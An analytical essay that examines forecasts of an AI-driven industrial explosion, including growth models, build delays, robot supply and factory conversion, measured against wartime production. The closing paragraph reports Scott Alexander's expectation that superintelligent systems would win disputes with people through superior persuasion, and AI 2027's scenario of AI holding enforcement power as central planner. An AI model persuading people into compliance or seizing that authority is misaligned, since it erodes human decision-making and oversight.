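Denain and Rivière's humanoid forecast falls when they count parts, mainly because of reducers, the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year. At six per humanoid, that is enough for at most 500,000 robots, with none left for other uses. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, because reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. These are good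 reasons to expect growth, but they don't establish how large it would be.

The estimate of factory space is also uncertain. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on a factory that the robot maker Agility built to make 10,000 humanoids a year, and they assume it will reach 60 percent of that target. It currently makes 150 to 500. They support the assumption by noting that car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as the factory would make robots at that rate.

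In this forecast, build time is a wait at the start, before new factories can lift output above its existing trend. A two-year wait, as in most Western countries, means 18 fewer months of accelerated growth than a six-month wait, the fastest in China. At annual ratios of 1.4 to 2.2, output at the end of 2030 would be lower by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. The difference between the two ratios changes output by a factor of about four over three years, so the choice of historical cases matters at least as much as where the factories are.

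Denain and Rivière estimate what today's industry could do with unlimited money and customers. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their estimates would be too high if buyers waited to see whether the robots worked, and too low if AI could remove much of the delay in building factories.

### Ten times the output from the same people

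Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, expect AI systems to direct human workers before robots can replace them. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each job and advise them as they worked. They get the tenfold gain by multiplying a factor of about two for more productive workers, three for better-run organizations and two for extra manual workers, as people who lose office jobs to AI take physical ones. The product is 12, which they round to ten.

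All three factors look generous. The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, so the first factor assumes that advice can make almost everyone as good as the best. Forethought bases the second on a threefold gap between top firms and the average firm, but better organization would close only part of that gap. The third part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, addresses the same question with American data. In those data, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant in its industry. Binder attributes only a third of the spread to things AI could supply, such as management and research, which implies a gain of about 12 percent. The two measures may not count the same inputs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

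For its third factor, Forethought assumes that twice as many manual workers would make twice as much. But they would also need more machines and floor space, and in the wartime aircraft industry floor space grew along with hours worked. If labour has a weight of two thirds in production, as Ilzetzki assumed for aircraft plants, doubling it with the same capital raises output by about 60 percent. Replacing Forethought's second factor with Binder's figure and its third with this one reduces the overall gain from 12-fold to about 3.6-fold. One reason Forethought gives for rounding up is that AI might find better methods than any firm uses today, but nobody has measured how much that would add.

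### Two routes to a doubling every year

Forethought estimates how long the stock of robots would take to double once robots can do all physical work. One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which added about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital it used. If all of that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought expects day-and-night operation to offset labour costs and AI direction to speed up growth two- to fourfold, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

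The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in about five months. But to double the stock of robots in five months, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks. Today's price of a robot also spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years of production, while an economy that doubles in one year has to recover that cost roughly ten times as fast. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to between one and two years. It then halves the result, assuming that human design and management make up half of a robot's cost and that AI would do this work almost for free. That share is a guess, and Forethought puts less weight on this estimate.

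It also predicts that growth will accelerate as robots get cheaper. It estimates from learning curves in other industries that the robot stock would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. An 80 percent learning curve halves the cost after about three doublings, in the middle of that range. However, Lafond and colleagues attributed only half of the wartime fall in costs to experience, and the rest to a trend over calendar time. If that split holds for robots, it would take about six doublings for experience alone to halve the cost. The trend would contribute little, because few years would pass between doublings.

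### Capital that copies itself

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces Forethought's single ratio with a model of 398 industries. The model uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

In a hypothetical economy with two industries, one makes materials and the other makes machines. Each industry needs a dollar's worth of machines for every dollar of yearly output, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. Making a dollar's worth of materials uses up 20 cents of materials, and making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 40 cents.

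If this economy makes $100 of machines a year, it must also make $50 of materials, because the machine makers use $40 and the materials industry uses $10 itself. Producing that $150 of output takes $150 of machines. Of the $100 of new machines, $15 replace worn-out ones and $85 add to the stock. The stock grows at a rate of 85/150, or 0.57 a year, so it doubles in ln 2 / 0.57 = 1.2 years.

Written for many industries, the same accounting is

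x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, Ax is what the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, Bx is the capital in place, and g is the growth rate. Consumers get nothing in this model. One mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the fastest rate the economy can sustain, called the *von Neumann growth rate*.

Binder assumes that robots, at $30,000 each, and computing power replace every human worker. He then adds other costs one at a time. The first pair of columns in the table is for plants that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, and the second pair is for plants that never stop.

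| Step | Growth per year, emergency hours | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, no stops | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.2 |

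Consumption slows growth the most. The last row assumes people save at a rate economists would consider optimal, about half of output in the first pair of columns. Britain spent 55 percent of its national income on the military in 1941, so a government can divert that much for a few years under threat of invasion. Binder argues that competition between countries and firms would push them to reinvest most of their output. The tables can't show whether voters would accept that for long in peacetime.

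Longer hours also raise growth. With free labour, growth is 0.61 a year at the hours American plants work now, instead of 0.85. Even at the end of 1942, the median wartime aircraft plant ran at about half of full utilization. Robots could fill the shifts that those plants left thinly staffed.

### What a delay costs

In an economy that grows quickly, a machine that spends a year in an unfinished factory misses a large part of a doubling. Suppose that capital would copy itself at rate r if every new machine started work at once, but that each one has to wait T years. The additions to the working stock today are machines that the economy made T years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate therefore satisfies

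g = r · e^(−gT)

The table solves this for two invented economies.

| Wait before new capital starts work | Doubling time if r = 0.8 | Doubling time if r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Making capital twice as productive halves an economy's doubling time if the capital can be built instantly, but shortens it by less than a third if building takes two years. The faster an economy could grow without build delays, the larger the share of that growth it loses to them, and the less it gains from better machines.

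Binder's full model has separate lags for buildings and equipment. These are its growth rates at emergency hours, with robots and computing included and mining costs at today's level.

| Lag for structures | Growth per year, no equipment lag | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, half-year equipment lag | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
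| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 1.5 |

With no equipment lag, cutting the lag for structures from two years to three months raises growth from 0.49 to 0.73 a year and shortens the doubling time from about 1.4 years to 0.95. An eightfold cut in the lag therefore makes growth about one and a half times as fast. If equipment takes half a year, the same cut raises growth only from 0.46 to 0.61. Wartime planners had the same problem when factories sat empty until the machine tools came.

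These lags are about half as long as build times, because builders spend money gradually during construction. A two-year lag corresponds to a four-year project, and a three-month lag to a factory built in six months, such as Tesla's in Shanghai. Most factories take one to two years to build, which gives growth of 0.60 to 0.68 in the first growth column. If they were all built as fast as Tesla's, growth would rise to 0.73, an increase of 7 to 22 percent.

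Because this growth compounds, an economy with a three-month lag would after ten years be 3.7 times as large as one with a one-year lag, and 11 times as large as one with a two-year lag. Build time therefore has little effect on whether an automated economy could double every year or two, but a large effect on which of two competing economies is ahead a decade later.

Halving the build time also leaves out the slow rise from first output to full output. New wartime aircraft plants took an average of 18 months to produce an acceptable aircraft and 31 months to reach full operation. If spending was even over the first 18 months and output then rose steadily, the average dollar took about 15 months to become fully productive, compared with nine if the rise in output is ignored. In the one-machine formula with r = 0.8, a 15-month wait reduces growth to about 0.45 a year, so an economy expanding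 at wartime start-up speeds would double about every year and a half.

### Which delays remain in the model

Binder's third part gives each industry its own lag, based on how long projects take. In the AI-management version, he removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes physical work goes at the fastest speeds builders have already achieved. He keeps the minimum times set by physics or biology, such as the time for concrete and furnace linings to cure, for crops to grow, and for a new chip plant to raise the share of its chips that work. Growth is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 from the two simple lags, so the extra detail changes little.

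In the terms used for the war, Binder assumes that organizational delay disappears and process delay stays. Capacity delay disappears too, because he counts only the time a product takes to make and leaves out the time a customer waits for it. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers in 2025 waited an average of 128 weeks. He reasons that the rest is a queue, and that an economy that had been growing steadily in the right proportions would have built enough transformer plants to avoid one. This reasoning is sound for the long run but doesn't cover the first years, when queues would be longest because every investor would want the same machines at once.

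The third part also estimates how much faster the economy could grow if production changed to suit machines. Factories without people need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and removing these raises growth to 0.88 a year. Builders could also make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since the economy would outgrow a 30-year machine within two years. And they could return to older methods. American input-output tables imply that, with free labour, the 1947 economy could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's. Later manufacturers saved labour by using more machinery per unit of output, which makes sense only when workers are expensive.

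Combining these changes, Binder puts the maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This result is much less certain than the first part's. The savings from removing offices are easy to defend, but his limits on how cheaply equipment could be built are estimates by the AI model Claude, not backed by test data. Delays also reduce growth more at these speeds, so the estimate depends heavily on builders matching the fastest demonstrated times everywhere.

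### The first doubling

All of the rates so far are for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. The American economy is far from that mix. Construction is 4.7 percent of output now and would be nearly 20 percent, and machinery would go from about 1 percent to 17 percent.

Binder also modelled the move from one mix to the other, with the economy divided into 71 industries. In the model, a planner allocates all output, consumption stays at today's level, and plants run at emergency hours. Machinery and metals output doubles within months because those industries start small. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Energy output would double in 2.4 years if new capital started work at once, but in around four years with a lag of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment. Binder (2026),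 in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the same four years for electricity and expects the next doubling to take two more.

Build time matters far more for the first doubling of energy than for steady growth. The same two lags lengthen the first doubling by about two thirds, but they lengthen the steady doubling time by about a fifth, from 0.88 to 1.05 years. The delays add up because the economy has to build in stages. It needs more machine tools before it can make more turbines, and more turbines before it can run more factories.

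The simulation exaggerates the wait by starting with no projects under way, whereas a real economy always has factories half built. Other assumptions understate it. The model's planner knows every industry's future needs, so it makes none of the mistakes that produced the aluminium shortage of 1942, and no investor holds back to see whether the boom will last.

Reusing existing capital helps little in Binder's model, unlike in the war, when American car factories provided tools, floor space and workers. Letting the planner demolish it and reuse the parts brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most. Much of the country's existing capital is housing, shops and offices, which are little use for making machinery, and much of the rest produces things that people still need. Binder also finds that postponing purchases of durable goods makes almost no difference, since they are less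 than 2 percent of consumption. The car industry mattered so much in 1942 partly because the government wanted trucks, engines and aircraft, which were close to what the industry already made. An economy trying to double its electricity supply has no comparable industry to convert.

### What full automation has to mean

Binder's and Forethought's fastest estimates depend on machines doing all of the work. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth from AI are really predicting that full automation won't happen. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

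The reply is right about the number of workers but assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If it needs skilled electricians or experienced machine setters, people can't move to it until they have trained. A human task that needs few workers can also slow growth if every new factory has to wait for it. Suppose an economy with r = 0.8 could start up new capital at once, except that a human inspector must approve each plant, which takes a year. Its doubling time would be 17 months instead of 10, however few inspectors it employed. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because some state or country would allow the factories and profit from them. That is plausible for a country with its own steel, chips and energy, but less so for one that has to import machines from countries that refuse.

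The cost of automated labour is another weak point. Binder's central estimate of the computing power needed to replace a person comes from a study of the human brain whose plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. When he makes robots and computing ten times as expensive, growth at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which still doubles the economy every year and a half. But a tenfold increase doesn't reach the top of the range. Replying to comments as djbinder, he accepted that computing a thousand times more expensive could be "a strong drag on economic growth", though he expects falling costs to end the drag soon. He also doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, but says he hasn't looked in detail and that his tables could hide a shortage inside a larger industry.

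Energy is a smaller but not negligible problem for growth. If the economy stopped burning fossil fuels and ran on solar panels with batteries, at costs projected for 2030, growth before accounting for lags would be 0.45 a year. That is slightly slower than growth in an economy that kept burning fossil fuels but had a two-year lag on every structure. With nuclear power instead of solar, growth before lags would be 0.50 a year.

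Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, and Binder largely concedes it by describing his result as a maximum rate. The calculation rules out one reason for expecting slow growth, that factories and machines take too long to reproduce themselves. It can't show whether or when robots will be able to install a transformer without help.

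## The argument from the war to AI: where the comparison holds and where it may fail

Binder's fastest growth rates rest on the assumption that AI would remove nearly all organizational delay. Wartime industry is the best evidence that much of this delay can be removed quickly, and some AI forecasters rely on it directly. They reason that wartime factories spent much of their time waiting for drawings, schedules, trained workers and decisions, and that AI systems could supply all of these faster than the engineers and officials of the 1940s. In their argument, robots would then lift the limit that Britain reached in 1943, when it ran out of people, and countries would put up with the disruption for fear of falling behind their rivals.

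Most advocates make only part of this argument. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose ideas have influenced many people in AI companies, expects AI to improve software first, because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said AI systems could later manage human workers "as executives and coaches". Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought also expect AI to direct people before robots replace them. Binder emphasizes that however cheap machines become, "you cannot manufacture new workers", though robots would change that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, also treats human labour as the main bottleneck.

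### Turning car factories into robot factories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the forecast that draws most openly on the war. In its month-by-month scenario, AI systems overtake people at nearly all mental work by early 2028. In the ending where developers slow down to make their systems safe, a fictional American AI company starts buying car factories in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car plants might make 100,000 robots a month after conversion. By the middle of the year, production is on course for a million a month, counting self-driving vehicles and assembly-line machines as robots. In the other ending, special zones without the usual regulations reach a million a month by the end of 2028.

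An appendix gives the wartime conversion of car factories to plane and tank production as the precedent. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that a million superhuman AI systems could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. Car engine factories took an average of 23 months to reach full operation after conversion to aircraft engines. A fifth of that is between four and five months, roughly the time from February to midsummer, which fits their dates.

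The number of robots is harder to justify. The estimate of 100,000 a month assumes one robot for each car a plant used to build. That seems reasonable, since Denain and Rivière found that car plants make about as many vehicles per square foot as a humanoid factory is designed to make robots. At that ratio, making a million robots a month would require every car plant in the country. The other 900,000 a month would have to come from more conversions, new factories, or the robot plants that the authors assume companies such as Tesla will have built by 2027.

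A million robots a month is also about 370 times as many as American factories install now. They installed 32,200 industrial robots in 2024, or about 2,700 a month, according to the website Vision of Humanity. American aircraft output grew 20-fold between May 1940 and its peak almost four years later, and synthetic rubber output, which started from almost nothing, grew nearly 90-fold in three years. Robots are much smaller than bombers, so their output could grow faster, but it would require many more parts. If a quarter of the million were humanoids with six planetary reducers each, they would use 18 million of these gearboxes a year, six times what the world makes now.

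Even forecasters who expect an industrial explosion mostly expect a slower start. Forethought thinks that making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfected design. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, the robot count passes 20 million around the fourth year.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends the speed of the conversion in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He cites Willow Run, which was building a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. He credits this to almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. The scenario's argument is that if 1940s bureaucrats could do it in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of this step himself, although he can object only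 "based on vague heuristics".

Willow Run's history gives him better grounds. It was a new factory, not a conversion, and it took 19 months to produce its first bomber. One year after the Army's letters of intent, work inside the building had been under way for three months. To be finishing a bomber an hour by then, Ford would have needed complete drawings and most of its 30,000 dies at the start. Better planning could have supplied the drawings, but someone would still have had to cut the dies.

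Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a very large data centre in about a tenth of the normal time. They rightly treat it with "a massive grain of salt". The building already existed, and much of the power came from rented turbines, so the project is weak evidence of what good management can do by itself.

### An invented factory schedule

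The time an AI planner could save depends on which parts of the schedule are held up by planning. A hypothetical factory might need eight months of design and permits, six months to put up the structure, six months for the equipment to arrive, and four months of installation and testing. Done one after another, these steps take 24 months. If AI cuts design and permits to one month, the factory opens after 17 months, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

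In general, if organizational delay makes up a share s of the schedule and AI speeds that share up k times, the whole schedule becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. Here s is one third and k is eight. Even an infinite k would only raise the gain to 1.5. To make a schedule five times as fast in this way, organizational delay would have to fill at least four fifths of it.

Larger gains come from overlapping the steps, and from using buildings and machines that already exist.

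| Schedule | Months | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in sequence | 8 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 24 | 1 |
| Design and permits take one month | 1 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 17 | 1.4 |
| Same, with equipment ordered when construction starts | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | 2.2 |
| Same, but the equipment is already in stock | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | 2.2 |
| Existing building, but equipment still to be ordered | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | 2.2 |
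| Existing building and equipment in stock | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4.8 |

A factory needs both a building and equipment before it can open, so having only one of them ready saves no time. The wartime engine plants had buildings but had to wait for equipment, and converting them took about as long as building from scratch. Only a builder with both gets close to the fivefold speedup in *AI 2027*. A few early buyers might find idle buildings and spare machines, but thousands of factories starting at once would soon use up the stock.

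Overlapping design and construction also reduces the time AI can save. Suppose the builders ordered equipment and started the structure two months into the design, much as the Pentagon's contractors began with only a few drawings. With permits in hand, they could open the factory after 12 months without any AI. Using AI to finish the design in one month would then save them one month instead of seven. Crews would also work from finished drawings, so they would have less to rip out later.

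The eight months also include some decisions that AI can't make. If four of them are spent waiting on a permit office that keeps its usual pace, even instant design gives a speedup of only 1.2 times. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman answers that unlimited cheap AI lawyers would make paperwork easier and that AI could do much of the officials' work too. That would help with a backlog, but less when the office is waiting for residents to object.

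### AI planners and human workers

If AI directs people but has no capable robots, the best wartime precedent is Boeing's Seattle plant, where reorganized work let newcomers build B-17s in far fewer hours than the craftsmen they replaced. In *AI 2027*, AI shows each worker through a phone or headset where the next piece goes. This extends the method used at Douglas, where drawings let beginners assemble aircraft.

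A shortage of managers also slowed the wartime aircraft companies. AI could largely remove that limit, because a company could run as many copies of a good planner as it had chips for.

AI could also find more uses for existing machines. In 1940 the car companies said that few of their tools could make munitions, though they had their own reasons to give a low figure. By mid-1942 most of those tools were on war work. Matching thousands of machines to thousands of parts is a search problem, and a buyer with good software wouldn't have to rely on the owner's estimate.

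Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants gained most from new orders when they were already near full capacity, apparently because new methods were costly to install. AI might lower that cost. In the simplified example based on his model, only the busy plant would save enough to justify a method that cost 0.5 to install. If AI cut that cost to 0.1, the quiet plant would adopt the method too. The quiet plant would still save only a fifth as much as the busy one, so AI could spread good methods widely without producing gains as large as the wartime ones everywhere.

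Much of the fall in build times at the Liberty yards came from putting more labour into each ship per day, rather than from reducing the labour hours each ship needed. An AI planner could arrange the work so that more people could do it at once, but in a fully employed economy those people would have to leave other jobs.

More output would also take more energy. American use of fuels and primary electricity rose 46 percent between 1939 and 1944, according to the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, quoted in *Engines of Power* (2021). Current official statistics show real output rising about 90 percent in the same years, more than in the older series that Harrison used. The war economy therefore got about 1.3 times as much output from each unit of energy. If AI-directed workers managed the same improvement, the tenfold rise in physical output that Forethought thinks possible would take between seven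 and eight times as much energy. Some processes might improve more, but probably not enough to avoid a very large expansion of power supply.

### Robots and the shortage of people

Capable robots could supply the extra labour per day that planners can't. Wartime aircraft plants lost many of their new workers and had thinly staffed later shifts, but robots wouldn't quit and could work through the night. They could also be cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

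The war offers no precedent for manufacturing a workforce of robots. The closest comparison is probably machine tools, which went from shortage to surplus in about two years. Robots could follow a similar course, in which case they would relieve a labor shortage only after a delay while factories built enough of them.

Earlier attempts to run factories without people went badly. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* describes the "factory of the future" that General Motors began building in Saginaw, Michigan, in the 1980s. Its robots couldn't tell car models apart, attach bumpers or paint properly, and the company eventually closed the plant. Binder replies that industrial arms of that era couldn't see or think. People have handled radioactive materials with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and he takes this as proof that a machine under competent control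 can do skilled physical work.

The reply works for telling car models apart, which cameras and software can now do. But The Economist also notes that most factories are still far from what General Motors wanted, and perception isn't the only obstacle. The Mesquite shell plant struggled mainly because its machines misshaped and cracked the steel, which better perception wouldn't have prevented.

Robots also have to be reliable before they are much use. Shulman argues that if a self-driving car had ten times as many accidents as a human driver, its insurance would cost more than the driver's wages. Robots that often jammed an assembly line would likewise cost more than they saved. The gains from AI planning could therefore arrive gradually, while the gains from robots might be small for years and then come quickly.

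### Slack, parts and suppliers

The American expansion began with 8.1 million unemployed people, and no rich country has slack on that scale now. AI might create some. In *AI 2027*, people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the new industrial zones for very high pay. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the first boom, and that higher prices would bring idle and underused plants back into production. The wartime record supports both claims about workers, since most of the people who built B-24s at Willow Run had never worked on an aircraft before.

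Laying off office workers doesn't free any machine tools, though. The government freed them in 1942 by stopping car production. Today a rich enough company could free some of them by buying the plants. Car makers held back in 1941 because they feared losing sales to one another, and a buyer that owned the plants wouldn't have that worry. Alexander points out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined.

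Conversion could therefore start a robot industry, but Binder estimates that reusing existing capital would do little to speed up energy supply growth.

Supply chains are a more serious difference, because today's advanced products depend on specialized firms in many countries. Shulman gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Some of its suppliers make parts that nobody else makes and have no other use. He expects these parts to become cheaper if the world orders far more of them, which is plausible, but the suppliers would need time to expand. After Japan cut off America's supply of natural rubber, the United States took two years to produce synthetic rubber in volume, even though the chemistry was known.

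In *AI 2027*, AI systems stay on the phone with every supplier and track every part. That would help with late deliveries and confused orders, but it would not help if a government banned the sale. On this point, the wartime comparison fits China better than the United States. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories, and Chinese firms took close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025.

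In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one. The Soviet Union is some evidence that they could, since it outproduced Germany in tanks while devoting about two thirds of its output to the war. But the effort left the rest of the Soviet economy close to collapse.

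### New designs and old rules

Modern products are more complex than wartime ones in some ways, but the number of parts isn't the main problem, since a 1940s bomber had hundreds of thousands. Wartime conversion was fastest for familiar products such as trucks and took much longer for aircraft engines.

In *AI 2027*, factories would start building newly designed robots within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect simulation to replace much of the physical testing, but not all of it. The risk resembles that of the B-29, whose tests kept revealing faults after the factories had committed to earlier drawings. A faulty robot is less dangerous than a bomber that catches fire, and its makers could fix a software fault on every unit overnight, but a weak joint would still require a recall.

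Constant redesign can also lower productivity. Field blames part of the wartime fall in manufacturing productivity on sudden switches to unfamiliar products, and in *AI 2027* the switching would never end, because each generation of robots builds more advanced factories for the next. AI might make each changeover less disruptive and keep parts arriving on time. But the Soviet Union got its high output from long runs of a few simple weapons, which is nearly the opposite of constant redesign.

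People today are also less willing to accept suspended rules, or accident rates like those in the first months of the Pentagon's construction. Shulman argues that a place like Dubai would welcome construction that other places forbade, and that the profits would put pressure on them to follow. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it would take only "a few countries to break ranks". Robots would also keep people away from the most dangerous work, so builders could work fast with fewer deaths.

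This is a good answer for factories that can be built anywhere, but power lines and data centres need particular sites and neighbours who will accept them. In 2026 even Texas paused its grid approvals. Suspending rules doesn't always save time, either, as the Army found at Mesquite.

### Rivalry and conflicting interests

Alexander argues that governments would have no choice. He writes that if full automation lets an economy grow by 50 percent a year and a half-hearted version only 25, delaying for more than a year or so is "slow-motion national suicide". Fear of a rival could raise investment. In Binder's transition model, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if the country reinvests as much as it can use, compared with 3.8 years at roughly today's savings rate. Neither figure allows for construction time.

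But fear mobilizes industry slowly when the danger isn't immediate. Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, and a year later car companies were still building as many cars as they could. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the American shell industry billions of dollars, but output grew only 2.6-fold in four years. Robots differ from shells in that private investors could expect large profits from them without waiting for a government order. These investors would also bid against one another for the same machines.

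That competition raises the hardest question about AI planning, which is whether it can help when the parties disagree. Some wartime delays came from a lack of information, such as those caused by Ford's incomplete drawings and the missing parts in Kansas, and AI could have dealt with those. Others came from disagreements. Aircraft makers refused to sign contracts in the summer of 1940 because they didn't want to bear the risk, and railroads opposed pipelines because they would lose business. Better planning would not have settled either dispute. The government settled the first one by changing the tax rules and then paying for most of the plants.

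Alexander expects superintelligent systems to get their way in such disputes because they would be better than people at persuasion. Nobody can test that yet, but the aluminium shortage shows how much authority matters. Contractors padded their orders because padding got them more metal, so even a careful plan based on their requests would have divided it wrongly. The War Production Board fixed this by setting allotments it had the power to enforce. In the special zones of *AI 2027*, AI is the central planner and has that power. If companies and governments used AI only as an adviser, it could tell them how to divide the metal, but they would still have to agree to take less.
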